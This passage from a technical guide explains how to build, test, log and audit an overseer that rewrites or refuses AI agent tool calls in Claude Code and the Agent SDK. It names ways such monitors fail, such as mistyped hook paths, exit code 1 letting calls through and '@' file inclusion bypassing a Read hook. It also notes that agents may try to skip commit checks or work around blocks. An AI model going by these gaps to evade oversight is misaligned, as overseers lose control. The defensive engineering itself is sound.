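For actions that change something, the developer should also check the state of the world, by a route the overseer doesn't alter. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, do this with a postcondition, a list of everything that must be true if the action worked. They warn against checking only that something exists, because a half-finished record also exists. Last month's backup would pass such a check too, so the postcondition for the backup could be that the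 file is at the path Claude named, is newer than the start of the session and contains every customer.

Finally, the developer should confirm before each session that the overseer is running. In Claude Code, a hook never runs if its path in the settings is mistyped. On Windows without Git Bash, a hook that matches only the `Bash` tool never runs either, because Claude uses PowerShell there. If a user mentions a file with `@` in a prompt, Claude Code normally inserts its contents without a tool call, so a hook that hides `.env` from the Read tool has no effect. For this case, Anthropic recommends a rule that denies reads of the file.

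Before each measurement, Toyoda and colleagues send an action that the overseer must deny, and proceed only after seeing both the denial and its log record. A rewriting overseer needs a similar probe. A developer could send `echo probe > /tmp/probe.txt`, then check from outside the agent that the file is in `/tmp/sandbox` and that the log has a matching entry.

### How many tests are enough

Small error rates add up over a long session. If the overseer rewrites 2% of calls and 5% of those rewrites mislead the agent, the chance that a given call misleads it is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. In a session of 100 calls, the chance of at least one misleading result is

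1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%.

This assumes that every call carries the same risk and that the calls are independent. In practice, rewrites cluster, because an agent that works in `/tmp` sends many commands there. If the overseer rewrote 20% of calls in one session out of ten and none in the others, the average would still be 2%. The chance of a misleading result would be about 63% in the sessions with rewrites and zero in the rest, or 6.3% overall. Clustering would therefore affect fewer sessions but cause more errors in each affected session.

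A developer can limit the 5% figure by testing. If the true fault rate is f, the chance that 300 independent tests all pass is (1 − f)^300. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 1%, so after 300 tests without a fault, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%. (This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.) If 2% of calls are rewritten, a 1% fault rate would give a 100-call session about a 2% chance of a misleading result. Lowering that chance below 1% requires a fault rate of at most 0.5%, and showing that takes about 600 tests without a fault. One fault in 300 tests raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

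The tests have to be independent too. If a developer runs 30 commands ten times each and every command always gives the same outcome, the 300 runs count as only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. The bound also applies only to the mix of commands in the sample. The best source is a random sample of commands that agents have proposed, with a separate count for each rule so that good results for a common rule don't hide errors from a rare one.

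### Writing the notice

Suppose an agent proposes `git commit --no-verify -m "Fix dates"`, the overseer removes the flag, and one of the project's checks fails. How the agent interprets the error depends on what the overseer tells it about the change.

| Notice | What the agent reads besides the error | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | (nothing) | Git ignored the flag, or the flag doesn't work here |
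| General | "An overseer may remove options from Git commands in this project. It does not change commit messages or files." | The overseer may have removed the flag |
| Specific | "The overseer changed this command to `git commit -m "Fix dates"`. It removed `--no-verify` because commits in this project have to go through the project's checks." | The check ran because of the overseer, and the code needs fixing |

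Without a notice, the agent may look for another way to skip the checks. The general notice gives the agent a reason to suspect the overseer but leaves it guessing. The specific notice takes about 30 words and includes the agent's next step.

The general notice belongs in the agent's standing instructions. In Claude Code, these go in `CLAUDE.md`, the file Anthropic recommends for instructions that never change. The specific notice goes in `additionalContext`.

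A hook that runs before the command writes its notice before anyone knows the outcome, so the notice should describe the change and not claim that the checks ran or that the commit succeeded. It should also describe this call, not the present state of the machine. When a user resumes a session, Claude Code shows Claude the saved notice again without rerunning the hook, so "the backup is in `/tmp/sandbox`" may no longer be true. The notice should state the change first, because a long command can push it past 10,000 characters, and Claude Code then puts it in a file and gives Claude only the file's path and a preview.

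### Keeping the log

The log entry for the same commit, with the specific notice, could look like this:

```json
{
  "session": "abc123",
  "call": "toolu_01",
  "time": "10:14:07",
  "proposed": "git commit --no-verify -m \"Fix dates\"",
  "executed": "git commit -m \"Fix dates\"",
  "rule": "keep-git-checks, version 3",
  "result": "exit code 1: date tests failed",
  "result_shown": "same",
  "agent_told": "The overseer changed this command to ...",
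  "user_told": null
}
```

If the agent received no notice, `agent_told` would be `null`. If it received the general notice, the field would identify the version of the standing instructions that the agent had read. If it received a specific notice, a real entry would store the full text of that notice.

The `agent_told` field is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell afterwards whether a rewrite was open or silent. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a log lacks a field that a rule depends on, an auditor can't determine whether the system complied with the rule, however many events the log contains. Here the rule might be "tell the agent about every changed path".

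They list five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. Context includes failed attempts. In their example, an agent sends an email after the overseer blocked an earlier version. The final email alone doesn't show whether the agent fixed the problem or worked around the block, so the log must include refusals and retries as well as rewrites.

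Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of trustworthiness for records. At the first, anyone can alter the record unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry contains a code computed from the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. At the fourth, a digital signature also lets outsiders verify the record. Over 1,000 calls, a system at the fourth level added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including its check of the action, while a model takes seconds to respond. They measured this on their own software and haven't yet demonstrated a complete audit with it.

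In the Agent SDK, the hooks that run before and after a call receive the same tool use ID, which links the two halves of a log entry. Anthropic warns that hooks for the same event run in parallel and finish in no fixed order, so a second hook may also have changed the call. The developer should therefore log the executed action from the hook that runs after the tool, which receives the arguments the tool was sent. Failed calls need their own hook. If the overseer must not act without a record, it has to write the first half of the entry before letting the call run, because a hook that logs in the background can't stop the action.

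If the overseer edits a result before the agent reads it, the log needs to include both the original and the edited version. Claude Code's telemetry captures the output before a hook edits it, so it doesn't show what Claude read. The log will also contain any passwords that appear in commands. The developer should redact or encrypt the passwords and keep the log where the agent can't read or change it.

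### Watching the live system

Three kinds of behavior suggest that a rewrite has misled an agent.

| Warning sign | How to count it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | The agent proposes the same action again within three turns | A network fault, or a command that needs repeating |
| Widening searches | The next search covers a larger folder or drops a condition, as in the RTK case | Ordinary exploration |
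| Results the agent calls strange | The agent writes that a result is unexpected or doesn't match its command | Agents often question correct results too |

Because each sign can have causes other than the rewriting, the developer should compare changed calls with unchanged calls to the same tool. If agents repeat 6% of changed calls and 5% of unchanged ones, the rule is probably harmless, but if they repeat 30% of changed calls, someone should read those sessions.

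These signs can't reveal a rewrite whose result looks normal, such as the redirected backup. The developer should also take a random sample of the write operations that the overseer changed and check whether the agent's reports match the actual state of the world.

A state check can also stop a confused agent from doing something twice. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with a method called verify-before-retry. After a timeout or another unclear result, software checks whether the action has already taken effect. It retries only if the check shows that it hasn't, and if the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again.

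A Gemini Flash-Lite agent attempted two simulated office tasks. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. Success on the first task, which required exactly one welcome message, rose from 64% to 100%. In a separate comparison, an agent that only checked did about as well as one that also retried, so most of the benefit probably came from the check.

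When an overseer rewrites actions, the check before a retry has to look for the effect of the action that was executed. Suppose an agent proposes a payment of 70, the overseer reduces it to 40 to stay within a budget, and the confirmation gets lost. If the software checks for a payment of 70, it will find nothing and pay again, so it has to check for 40 to find the payment and stop. The agent still needs to learn that only 40 was paid.

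### Falling back to refusal

The overseer should refuse an action and give a reason whenever it can't complete a tested rewrite. This includes when it can't parse the command, when the replacement fails a check, and when it can't write the log entry or deliver a required notice. If warning signs increase for one rule, the developer can switch that rule to refusal while investigating and leave the others running.

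The replacement action needs its own check. *Dynamic Admission Control* describes how Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, does this. Extensions that modify a request run first, and extensions that can only reject it then check the final version. Claude Code runs hooks in parallel, so one hook can't check another's rewrite. A developer can instead put the rewrite and the check in the same hook, or use Claude Code's permission rules, which apply to the changed input.

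A fallback also has to work when the overseer fails. In Claude Code, a script that exits with code 1, the usual sign of failure, normally lets the agent's original call go ahead, while code 2 blocks it. In the Agent SDK, if a callback catches its own error and returns an empty answer, the effect is the same as making no decision, even if the developer has set failures to block. Anthropic suggests testing the blocking setting for hook scripts by leaving the script missing and asking Claude to run `ls`, which should fail.

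The agent has to be able to tell that its action was refused. LangChain lets a person answer a tool call with "reject" or "respond", but the agent treats a "respond" message as the result of a successful call. If a developer uses "respond" to refuse a payment, the agent may report that the payment went through.

### A trial of the three responses

The trial compares refusal with a reason, open rewriting and silent rewriting. A developer runs an agent until it proposes an action on the list of permitted rewrites, then saves the session and the machine and makes three copies. In one copy, the overseer refuses the action and suggests the replacement. In the other two, it runs the same replacement but notifies the agent in only one of them. The overseer uses the same method in each copy until the run ends.

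Starting from a saved point ensures that every run includes an intervention and that all three agents have the same history. Any random faults in the environment should also be the same in each arm, as they were in the verify-before-retry experiment. The silent arm uses an execution-side rewrite, so testing a history rewrite would require a fourth arm.

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Task success | Check the final state against a postcondition written before the trial |
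| Turns | Count the model's turns from the saved point to the final report |
| Repeated attempts | Count later proposals that would have the same effect as the original action |
| False statements in the final report | Compare each statement about what ran, and where the results are, with the log and the machine |
| Unsafe proposals afterwards | Judge what the agent proposed, because the overseer may have made the executed action safe |

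The grader shouldn't know which arm a report came from. A report may mention the notice, which could reveal the arm, so it is better to give the grader one statement at a time, with the facts needed to check it.

Half the tasks should be ordinary and half should contain instructions planted by an attacker, with results reported separately for each. The main argument for silence concerns hostile agents, and ordinary tasks can't test it. If silence works as its supporters expect, agents in the silent arm should make fewer unsafe proposals on the attacked tasks. If they don't, no benefit offsets the false reports and wasted turns that silence causes. If the developer has trained the agent under the overseer, the trial is no substitute for testing the agent with the overseer switched off.

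The trial needs more runs than many agent experiments use. A developer needs about 200 tasks in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false reports from 20% to 10%, or possibly fewer if the analysis pairs the three copies of each task. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues used 25 runs per setting, and at that size even a fall in duplicate actions from 44% to 16% could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). Running one task ten times doesn't count as ten tasks, because the agent is likely to make the same mistake each time.
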